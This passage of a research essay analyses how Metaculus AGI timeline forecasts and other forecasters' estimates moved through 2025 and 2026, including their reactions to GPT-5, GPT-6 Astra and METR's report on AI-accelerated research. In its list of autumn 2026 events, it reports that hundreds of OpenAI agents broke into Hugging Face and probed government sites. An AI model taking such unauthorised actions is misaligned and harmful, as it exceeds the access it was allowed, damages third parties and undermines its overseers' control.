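Forecasts that nobody updated can't easily explain this, because by July the weak question had 109 more forecasters than it had in that copy, and the newest 109 forecasts held three quarters of the weight. Forecasters on the weak question therefore seem to have become slightly more optimistic in the first half of 2025, while those on the strong question became more pessimistic.

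As a result, the two dates moved apart. The gap was about 42 months in February, about 62 months in the summer and 68 months on 30 October. The February figure uses the weak AGI reading closest in time, a median of 14 October 2026. On the same 30 October page, the median time from weak AGI to superintelligence was only 32.8 months, so the inconsistency that Christopher King pointed out in 2023 had returned and was larger.

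The divergence suggests that the main cause was either a requirement that only the strong question has or a difference between the two crowds. *Forecasting AGI* named robotics as the probable limiting factor on the strong question. It included a guess that o3 would solve more than half of the APPS programming problems, compared with 22% for GPT-4, but reported no similar progress with robots. Someone who joined the strong question that spring and read its conditions had a good reason to choose a date later than the median.

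### The response to GPT-5

Between 9 August and 30 October, the strong median moved 11 months later, a change of 2.5 to 5 percentage points depending on which of the two curves one uses. The passage of time could account for about half of this change, and chance alone could produce a difference as large as the rest between two groups of forecasters of this size. The earlier move, from February to August, was a change of 7 to 12 points.

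On the weak question, the median moved later by six months between 31 August and 30 October. The timing fits a delayed disappointment with GPT-5, but it also fits forecasters returning in the autumn and updating for several months of drift at once. The drift since July was large enough by itself to account for the whole move.

GPT-5 had a clearer effect on some people who published their reasoning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecast when AI could fully automate AI research and development. He lowered the chance of this by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Most of the change in the 2029 forecast was a change of opinion, because if he had spread the 25% evenly over four years, the months since January alone would have reduced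 it to about 22%.

Greenblatt's argument relied on a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures programming tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought it quite possible that models would reach eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding the new kind of training behind o1 and o3, but the models fell short. The task length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024, but the faster pace might have come from a single jump with o3.

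He then extrapolated to when AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a month. If the length of tasks AI could do doubled every 170 days, as he expected, that would take about four years. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. Full automation of research would come later still, because he thought there was a substantial gap between month-long benchmark tasks and a research engineer's whole job.

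Greenblatt was reacting to the whole year, and GPT-5 was the last chance for the very fast progress he had considered possible. One reader asked whether he was making too much of a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That is a fair objection to any forecast that treats GPT-5 as the limit of what OpenAI could build, but it is weaker against Greenblatt's comparison of task lengths, which covered several companies' models. Kokotajlo said he broadly agreed with Greenblatt, and in August he moved his own AGI median from 2028 to the end of 2029.

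### Wiblin's explanation

Wiblin says people became pessimistic during the year because, after the first excitement about reasoning models, they lost hope that training on checkable problems would also help with messier tasks. By his account, the models became much better at mathematics, logic and programming but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told him that this had lengthened his own forecast, because training that carried over to messier tasks had been one plausible route to very rapid progress.

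Second, Wiblin attributed more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to letting them think for longer about each question. Companies could increase thinking time from almost none to about a minute, but the world didn't have enough computer chips to increase it to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary use. If he was right, much of the progress of 2024 and 2025 came from a gain that companies could make only once. The rise in METR's task lengths would also partly reflect higher spending. He noted that some AI agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer.

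Companies could instead spend more on training, which they pay for once rather than with every question. But reinforcement learning uses computing power very inefficiently. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether its answer was right, not which steps helped or hurt. On hard problems, most attempts fail. Wiblin cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that this training may be only a millionth as efficient as teaching a model to predict the next word of existing text. Expanding reinforcement learning another thousandfold would have taken more chips than existed.

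Older doubts also grew. AI systems don't build up skill on the job the way a new employee does, and Wiblin saw little visible progress on this "continual learning" in 2025. AI demonstrations were more impressive than AI's effect on most workplaces. And even if AI wrote all of a company's code, the company's research might speed up only modestly, because other steps would slow the work and further improvements get harder to find.

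Wiblin said that he wasn't very confident in this explanation, since companies had repeatedly found something new to expand when an old method stopped producing gains. The timing is also a problem, because he places the change of mood in the second half of 2025, but most of the strong median's delay came before 9 August.

His account explains the difference between the two questions better than it explains the timing of the changes. Forecasters who had expected such a transfer to bring forward even the model car test would move their strong date later once they lost that hope. Their weak date would move less, because three of the four tests in that question deal with language or school mathematics. Wiblin's remark that forecasts ended up later than before reasoning models existed is also true only of the strong question. On 30 October 2025 the weak median was 17 October 2027, about six months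 earlier than the 13 April 2028 that the site showed around the release of o1.

### The argument about cost

Wiblin later withdrew part of the argument about thinking time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), recorded in July 2026, he reported a Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks. It found that having AI complete a task had continued to cost around 3% as much as hiring a person, even as the tasks became much longer.

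The two findings are compatible because longer tasks cost more for everyone. Models were producing hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than a few years earlier, mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs. A person would also need longer for those jobs and would charge for the time. The relevant figure is the ratio

cost of the AI's work / cost of a person's work on the same task,

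and if both costs grow in proportion, AI doesn't become less economical. Models also used somewhat more reasoning than before on tasks of the same length, but the price of each word they produced had fallen. At 3%, a company could let a model think about 30 times longer before it cost as much as a person.

Wiblin cautioned that this was one analysis of one benchmark, but he no longer expected the cost of thinking time to hold AI back much in the next few years. His January episode had included an early sign of this. OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass a difficult reasoning test in late 2024, and a year later it matched that performance for $11.

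The retraction weakens the case for later dates, but Wiblin may still have been right about why people chose them. Forecasters in 2025 couldn't have known the Redwood result, and many may have believed that costs were becoming unmanageable. His points about inefficient training, weak transfer and continual learning don't depend on the cost ratio.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model*, and newspapers took it as a sign that AI was progressing more slowly than expected. The model estimates when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The old model had given 2027 to 2028 for a similar milestone, and the new one gave 2032.

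Most of that shift came from better modelling. The group had changed how it represented AI's contribution to AI research, and said this altered its views more than the new evidence of 2025 did. The result also depends heavily on assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the group's model has 33 parameters, and that the one describing whether each doubling of task length gets easier than the last could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

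Some newspapers made the revision look larger than it was by comparing the year the group had once considered most likely with its new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median, so part of the apparent delay came from switching measures.

The group's forecasts for AGI itself are closer to the Metaculus questions. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is harder than anything the weak question requires but involves no robot. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later, and Lifland's moved from 2031 in April to January 2035. Both shifts were about three and a half years, almost exactly as large as the strong median's after February. Most other forecasters also moved later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all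 cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks a group of well-known forecasters, and only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date across 2025. Many of these people read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

### Capabilities and expectations

AI progress didn't slow down in 2025 by the usual measures. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and Wiblin reports that the best available model had improved about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. GPT-5 was in the middle of that faster trend. People who forecast the year's benchmark results had been fairly optimistic, and they were right on average. But they badly underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion when the companies reached $30 billion.

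These results are hard to reconcile with simple disappointment, but forecasters can see all their benchmark predictions come true and still move AGI later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* distinguishes two reasons for expecting AGI late. One person may expect slow progress on benchmarks, while another expects fast progress but thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about AGI. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, as an example of two people who disagree about how strong that evidence is. Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is decades away.

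Many forecasters probably moved towards Erdil's position during 2025, as test scores kept rising but the models' usefulness at work lagged behind. That gap could justify a later date for a machine that can do most people's jobs. It is a weaker reason to push back a Metaculus date, because both questions are lists of tests, and rising scores bear directly on several of them. The main exception is the test that requires assembling a model Ferrari.

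## What moved the medians in 2026?

Neither AGI median moved much in the first seven months of 2026, and then both fell sharply. Between 26 July and 26 October, the weak median went from August 2028 to September 2027 and the strong median from October 2032 to November 2030. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. That release is the most likely single cause, but no reading is known from between 26 July and 26 October, and there was a lot of other AI news in those three months.

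### The readings

| Date of reading | Weak median | Days remaining | Strong median | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2025 | 27 September 2027 | 702 | May 2033 | 7.6 |
| 26 February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | 724 | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| 15 March 2026 | | | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| About 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 753 | | |
| 31 March 2026 | | | August 2032 | 6.4 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 734 | February 2033 | 6.7 |
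| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 759 | October 2032 | 6.2 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 312 | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 |

The weak median of 11 April 2028 comes from Longterm Wiki's undated copy. The copy's comment count suggested it was from late February, but on 26 February the median was still 20 February 2028, so the copy is more likely from March.

The October values come from a copy of the Metaculus page that a search index dates to 26 July, although all the storage record shows is that the copy existed by 26 October. Another copy dated 26 July has the much later medians in the table, which follow on smoothly from June's, so the two dates can't both be right. The number of comments also fits October better, because the weak question would have needed eight times its earlier rate of new comments to reach that page's count by 26 July, but only a little over twice that rate to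 reach it by 26 October.

Late October is the most likely date for the page's content, though the medians may have reached these values earlier in the autumn. The weak question's lower quartile on the page is 23 September 2026, so on 26 October more than a quarter of the probability would have been on past dates. The content could therefore be some weeks older than the copy. But the site does sometimes show lower quartiles that have passed. Another question on the page, about a "Manhattan/Apollo project" for AGI, has a lower quartile of 10 July 2026, which had passed on either date. This can happen because the timeline starts in 2020, and a broad curve around a near date extends into the past.

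### The first seven months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, when OpenAI also released GPT-5.5. Despite these releases, the median on the weak question moved 331 days later between 25 October 2025 and 26 July 2026. The passage of time accounts for 274 of those days, and the other 57 amount to about one percentage point on the June curve. As in 2025, passing time alone should have moved the median even later, by more than 331 days, so forecasters had probably become slightly more optimistic.

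The strong median moved from November 2033 in late January, the date Wiblin gave, to August 2032 by 31 March. Seven months of that shift came in the 17 days between 26 February and 15 March. The whole shift equals about five points on the June curve, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. Opus 4.6 is a reasonable explanation, especially since forecasters needed some weeks to return to the question. In July the median was October 2032, two months later than at the end of March, although Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in between.

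Opus 4.6 was not much of a surprise by the usual measure, METR's task lengths. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that it was slightly above the trend since 2024 for tasks that a model completes half the time, and on or slightly below it for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Forecasters who expected the trend to continue had already allowed for a model like this.

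Mythos Preview was further ahead. From its results on other benchmarks, Todd estimated a task length of about 40 hours at the 50% level, longer than any task in METR's set, and about six hours at the 80% level. The 80% estimate would mean six months of progress in two months. Someone who believed this, and changed nothing else, would bring every date forward by four months. That would be a gain of only about two points on the strong question, which is within the noise, and about five on the weak question, where it could have been offset by the four months that passed between the March and July readings.

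People forecasting AI programming reacted more strongly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2 April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought that task lengths were doubling every four months rather than every five and a half, because METR had revised its measurements and new models had continued the fast trend. Because of Opus 4.6, he also lowered his standard for an Automated Coder from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year.

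Little of that reasoning applies to the Metaculus questions. Better programming skills don't obviously help an AI assemble a model car or play an Atari game sooner, and according to Wiblin, forecasters lost confidence in 2025 that skill at problems with checkable answers would transfer to other tasks.

### The fall between July and October

The weak median fell by just under a year and the strong median by about two years, but the two changes were about the same size in probability. On the curves Metaculus showed on 20 June, the last copy with quartiles before the fall, forecasters gave weak AGI about a 38% chance of arriving by 3 September 2027 and strong AGI about a 35% chance of arriving by 8 November 2030. In October, both chances were 50%. The October curves give slightly smaller changes, so the shift was 9 to 13 percentage points on the weak question and 10 to 15 on the strong one.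 Chance would typically produce a shift of about three points.

Several events in this period could have affected the forecasts:

- On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.
- On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on an attack in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.
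- On 3 September OpenAI began to release Astra. The same day, ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported its scores on a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.
- On 12 September Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
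- Also in September, AI apparently solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Hundreds of results on other open problems followed by October. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that nobody had formally validated the prize result and that this could take years.
- By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, according to Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. Three days later, the press reported that it was shelving the next version of Astra.

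Two readings aren't enough to divide a 10-point change among these events, but some are more likely causes than others. The pauses should have moved the medians later, so they can't explain the fall. Their direct effect was probably small, because a two-week delay amounts to less than one point on either question. The September pause, however, was open-ended and could have mattered much more. If it had persuaded many forecasters that governments or companies would hold AI back for years, the upper quartiles should have moved later. Instead, they moved earlier between June and October, from March 2032 to November 2029 on the weak question and from June 2041 to October 2036 on the strong question.

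The reports on the Hugging Face attack could have moved the medians in either direction. A break-in by hundreds of agents working together is evidence of ability, but it also makes strict regulation more likely. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, so forecasters had already had ten days to respond to the basic news by the time of the July medians. Amodei's essay was also ambiguous. He wanted a slowdown because he thought AI was starting to speed up its own development, and a forecaster could accept his description of the technology while doubting that anyone would follow his advice. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

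The remaining possible explanations are Astra and the mathematical results. Astra's like-for-like score on ARC-AGI-3 was about twice the 30% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached on 24 July, two days before the July reading. Neither Metaculus question includes ARC-AGI-3, but the benchmark tests whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, which is much closer to the weak question's Atari test than programming is. The mathematical results are less relevant to the listed tests, since the weak question requires only school mathematics. They could still have changed forecasters' minds about whether AI can produce new ideas, and so about how quickly it will overcome the remaining obstacles.

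None of this news involved robots, yet the strong median moved as much as the weak one in percentage points. The simplest explanation is that forecasters expected more capable AI to speed up work on robotics too. Some may also have been keeping their dates consistent with each other. The gap between the weak and strong medians shrank from about 50 months in July to 38 in October. The October page gives a median of 28.1 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, so if a superintelligence could build the model car, the strong date was still about ten months too late to be consistent.

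New forecasters may also have moved the medians. The page rounds the number of forecasters, and it showed about 1,800 for the weak question in both July and October. Up to 99 people could have joined between those months without changing the rounded count, and that many new forecasts would have held about 70% of the weight. The same is true of the strong question, which had about 1,900 forecasters. A much smaller number of newcomers could have moved the medians only if earlier forecasters also revised their forecasts.

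### Montezuma's Revenge

One of the weak question's tests is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2026, the investor Joey Krug had Astra play the game, but he doubted that the run met the question's detailed requirements.

An impressive run can fall short in several ways. A general-purpose model may have read guides to the game during training, which makes it hard to say how much it learned by playing. Software that gives the model the positions of objects, or lets it restart from saved points, would weaken the claim that it learned from the screen on a fixed amount of play. Even a run that meets every requirement for the game leaves the question open unless the same system also meets the other three conditions.

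Forecasters had long considered the game the difficult condition in the weak question. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an earlier test of Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer through its screen. The tester was interested in the game because the weak question had seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and remained open mainly because one unified system had to learn to play it. Operator struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, which both matter when a small figure has to jump between ladders and ropes.

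However, a second Metaculus question suggests that some forecasters expected AI to learn Montezuma's Revenge early. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) requires AI to learn the game in less than 30 minutes, two hundred times faster than the weak question requires. In a copy from 5 November 2025, its median was 29 April 2026, more than 17 months before the weak question's median of 17 October 2027, recorded on 30 October 2025. If the same people had made both forecasts, they could hardly have expected the game to be the last of the weak question's requirements to be met. But only 62 people had forecast on the narrower question since 2021, and many may never have updated their forecasts.

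If Krug's run persuaded people that the last obstacle had gone, it should have moved the weak median much more than the strong one, because the strong question has no game test. The two medians moved by roughly the same amount, which is evidence against the run as the main cause. The comments are only slightly more helpful. From 20 June to the October copy, the weak question gained 65 comments and the strong question 16, but the weak question had drawn most of the discussion before then too. Both questions attracted comments two to three times as fast as in the preceding months, as one would expect if general AI news had brought people back.

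The run, or Astra's release itself, could explain the odd lower quartile of 23 September 2026. The question uses the date of the first public description, so a forecaster who thought Astra might already qualify would have good reason to keep some probability on September 2026, even in late October. It is at least as plausible that forecasters' probability curves were broad enough to include past dates.

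### Other forecasters before November

The AI Futures Project's forecasts, like the Metaculus medians, changed little between April and August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described their dates as slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance of a date by June 2027 and a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

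They had also added a method that doesn't depend on METR's task lengths. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If u is the uplift now, U the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder and d the doubling time, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates imply a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which surveys of Anthropic's employees implied, the date would be about November 2027. The starting value is the weak point. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, though it thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

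The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. In its survey from 20 April to 11 May, the experts' median for AGI was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), while Metaculus' strong median that spring was about 2032 or 2033. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. That definition is broader than either list of tests on Metaculus, although it doesn't require a robot. The survey closed almost four months before Astra's release, so it can't show how the same panel would have reacted to the release.

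The panel's record on narrower questions gives some reason to expect a revision. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, scored his own and others' forecasts in October 2026. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most people expected, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. However, Todd and most of the others had correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by then. Someone who measures AGI by professional work could accept the benchmark results and still forecast a late date.

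Lee also discusses the 2026 edition of investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which on 8 October predicted "AGI 2027". The report doesn't define AGI, so its date isn't usefully comparable with either Metaculus median.

### METR's report and the revisions of November

The largest revisions outside Metaculus followed a METR report, published on 5 November, about models that the public could not use. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, though people still directed the research.

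This result depends on the data points for Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the rate otherwise the same as before. He thinks the points for the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days after METR. All of them now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the stage at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work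 would arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues started from METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. That share of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7, so with AI, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. When they kept only the model's runs that matched 1.7, the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion.

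METR would not have been surprised if the true figure, estimated at 1.9, were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so a figure that low would have given little reason to revise forecasts. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Since the company's rate of progress had only about doubled, either they overestimated the benefit or most of it didn't reach the final models.

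Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing.

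Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, drew the more alarming conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the research that produces still better AI. Whether it will compound is the main point of disagreement, because a single year of faster progress can't establish whether each gain will make the next one easier.

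Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revisions but thinks some people went too far. In his thezvi post *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people were correcting an earlier mistake, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the acceleration publicly for months. The Metaculus medians fit this complaint fairly well, because they had fallen by 26 October, ten days before METR published. Forecasters there had already responded to at least some of the year's news.

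Another difference is that the AI Futures Project's dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI substantially, while Metaculus forecasters have to account for that possibility. Someone who read METR's report and became convinced both that AI was accelerating and that governments would now intervene could move their no-slowdown forecast much earlier and leave their Metaculus forecast unchanged. There is no known Metaculus reading after 26 October to show whether forecasters did this.

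## Could the shifts have been predicted in advance?

In June 2026 the median date for strong AGI was February 2033, and in a copy from four months later it was November 2030. Anyone who could foresee that change in June should have updated their forecast then. This reasoning underlies a rule of probability that forecasters should not expect their own probability for a fixed event, such as "strong AGI by the end of 2030", to rise or fall on average. The rule does not apply to the median date, which can drift later predictably even if forecasters' beliefs are all consistent.

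### The rule

Let p be today's probability of an event, and suppose that tomorrow's news will be one of several possibilities, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then

p = P(s₁) × P(event given s₁) + P(s₂) × P(event given s₂) + …

= the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities.

The second line follows because P(event given s₁) is the forecaster's probability tomorrow, after seeing s₁. The expected change is therefore zero.

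Forecasters can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision even when the expected change is zero. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They should be 99% sure that their probability will rise by one point, but the 1% chance of a 99-point drop cancels out the expected gain.

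Forecasts of AGI by a fixed date work the other way round. Suppose a forecaster gives a 37% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, including a 1% chance that it arrives this month. If the month passes without AGI, the probability should fall to 36/99, or about 36.4%. If AGI arrives, it goes to 100%. The average is

0.99 × 36.4% + 0.01 × 100% = 37%.

Most months should therefore bring a small fall, and a run of small falls is no sign of error.

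Carlsmith also says that forecasters should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. Someone at 25%, for example, should see at most an even chance of ever reaching 50%.

### Why the median date is different

Today's median can differ from the average of tomorrow's possible medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2028 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2060, and will learn next month which it is. The median is 2028 now, and next month it will be either 2028, with 60% probability, or 2060, with 40% probability, for an average of nearly 2041. The forecaster should therefore expect the median date to move back by almost 13 years on average, even though the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 60% now and will still average 60% next month.

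If the two percentages were swapped, the median would be 2060 and the forecaster should expect it to move about 13 years earlier. So a predictable shift in the median, in either direction, doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The median also moves later as time passes without AGI.

The average date does follow the rule, but it depends heavily on how much probability forecasters put on the distant future. The chance of AGI arriving by a fixed date has neither problem.

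### Strong AGI by the end of 2030

Three copies of the Metaculus data show quartiles for the strong question, from which one can estimate this chance. The estimates in the table assume that forecasters spread their probability evenly between each quartile and the median, and they place dates given only by month in the middle of the month. In the first copy, the end of 2030 comes 809 days into the 1,706 days between the lower quartile and the median, so the estimate is

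25% + 25% × 809/1,706 ≈ 37%.

| Date of reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance by end of 2030 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 13 October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 37% | Anthony |
| 20 June 2026 | 20 March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 | 36% | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 | 51% | Metaculus |

The even spread is a simplification, but a smoother curve, bell-shaped in the logarithm of the time remaining, gives similar figures of 39%, 38% and 51%.

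Between the first two readings, the median moved four months earlier and the upper quartile four years earlier, yet the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 hardly changed. Forecasters had mostly moved probability from the 2040s to the 2030s. Time had also passed. On the October 2025 curve, about 5.4 points of probability fell before 20 June 2026. Without any other news, the chance by the end of 2030 should have dropped to

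(36.9 − 5.4) / (100 − 5.4) ≈ 33%.

It was about three points higher than that, so forecasters had also become slightly more optimistic about the near term, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

The 14-point rise by October 2026 was a real change of forecast. If forecasters in June were consistent, they can't have expected it on average, but they could have thought it fairly likely. Under Carlsmith's limit, someone whose forecast is 36% can give up to about a 70% chance that it will one day reach 51%, if the other possibilities include large enough falls.

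Metaculus has asked forecasters to predict such a jump. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) asks about a fixed date, so the rule applies to it directly. *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* (Tamay) asks whether forecasts on a question about such parity will rise suddenly. The Manifold market *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* reproduces the text of Tamay's question, which requires the odds, p/(1 − p), to at least triple within two months. In autumn 2024 forecasters gave such a rise an 80% chance.

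That doesn't necessarily break the rule. The parity forecast was about 98% that autumn, and a rise of less than two points would triple the odds. Forecasters who are nearly sure that something will happen should expect to become surer. If the forecast had been 50%, it would have had to reach 75% to triple the odds, and forecasters could have given at most a two-thirds chance of getting there directly.

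### The Halloween extrapolation

In March 2023, in a comment on Leong's post about the new medians, Gabe M tried to predict future shifts by extrapolating past ones. His line fitted to the strong question's whole history fell by 5.5 years per calendar year, and his line fitted to the period from 2022 onwards fell by 16. He extended both to the day when the predicted date of AGI would be the current date. The first line gave 9 October 2025 and the second gave 31 October 2023.

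The arithmetic is simple. If the median is G years away and moves s years earlier per year, the gap closes by s + 1 years per year, because the calendar also advances. The wait is therefore

G / (s + 1).

With a median about ten years away and s = 16, this is 10/17 of a year, or seven months from late March. The line through the whole history gave a later date partly because it was less steep and partly because it didn't fit the latest forecasts. To reach October 2025 at that slope, it must have been at about 2040 in March 2023, when the actual median was around 2033. The result was also unstable, since an earlier download of the same data had given a slope of 6.5 and a date in June 2025.

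Both dates passed without AGI. In late October 2025, the median forecast for strong AGI was again in 2033, about where it had been when Gabe M drew the lines.

The Halloween date was inconsistent with the forecasts it was based on. In March 2023 forecasters gave strong AGI an even chance of arriving within ten years. Anyone who expected them all to be certain of its arrival by October should have been certain already. The medians had fallen because of news that surprised forecasters, such as PaLM and Gato in spring 2022. Extending the slope assumes that equally surprising news will keep coming at the same rate and always in the same direction, but the news would no longer surprise forecasters if they had good reason to expect that.

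One failed extrapolation doesn't show that the medians already reflected everything forecasters could have known. Someone who predicted in the summer of 2022 that the medians would keep falling for a few months would have got the direction right. The site's combined forecast can also keep moving in the same direction for a while because people update their forecasts at different times. In the first days of January 2025, for example, a reader who noticed that few forecasters had yet responded to o3 could reasonably have expected the strong median to fall further. That prediction would have been about when people log in, and it would have justified expecting a shift of a few points over a few weeks, but not extending the trend in a straight line all the way to AGI.

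### Too slow, then too strong?

A more serious criticism is that the Metaculus community revised its forecasts too slowly before 2022 and too strongly afterwards, when it was swayed by the prevailing mood. The evidence that it was too slow is that the median dates moved later during 2021, although gwern saw plenty of research supporting scaling that year, and that the median for weak AGI then moved ten years earlier in three weeks. On this view, people who understood GPT-3 should have allowed for GPT-4 in advance.

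Carlsmith gives the best account of how mood could take over. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the models of early 2023 he still felt a jolt of surprise. His essay is about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and his example imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If that person would then put the risk at 50%, and otherwise at 10%, the risk today should be

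0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But people imagine a distant model only vaguely. They may guess that they would put the risk at 20% after seeing it, and so put it at 18% today, then jump to 50% when they try the model, even though it is exactly as good as they expected. A forecaster of AGI dates could make the same mistake with each release. To avoid this, he proposes imagining the expected model and revising the forecast now.

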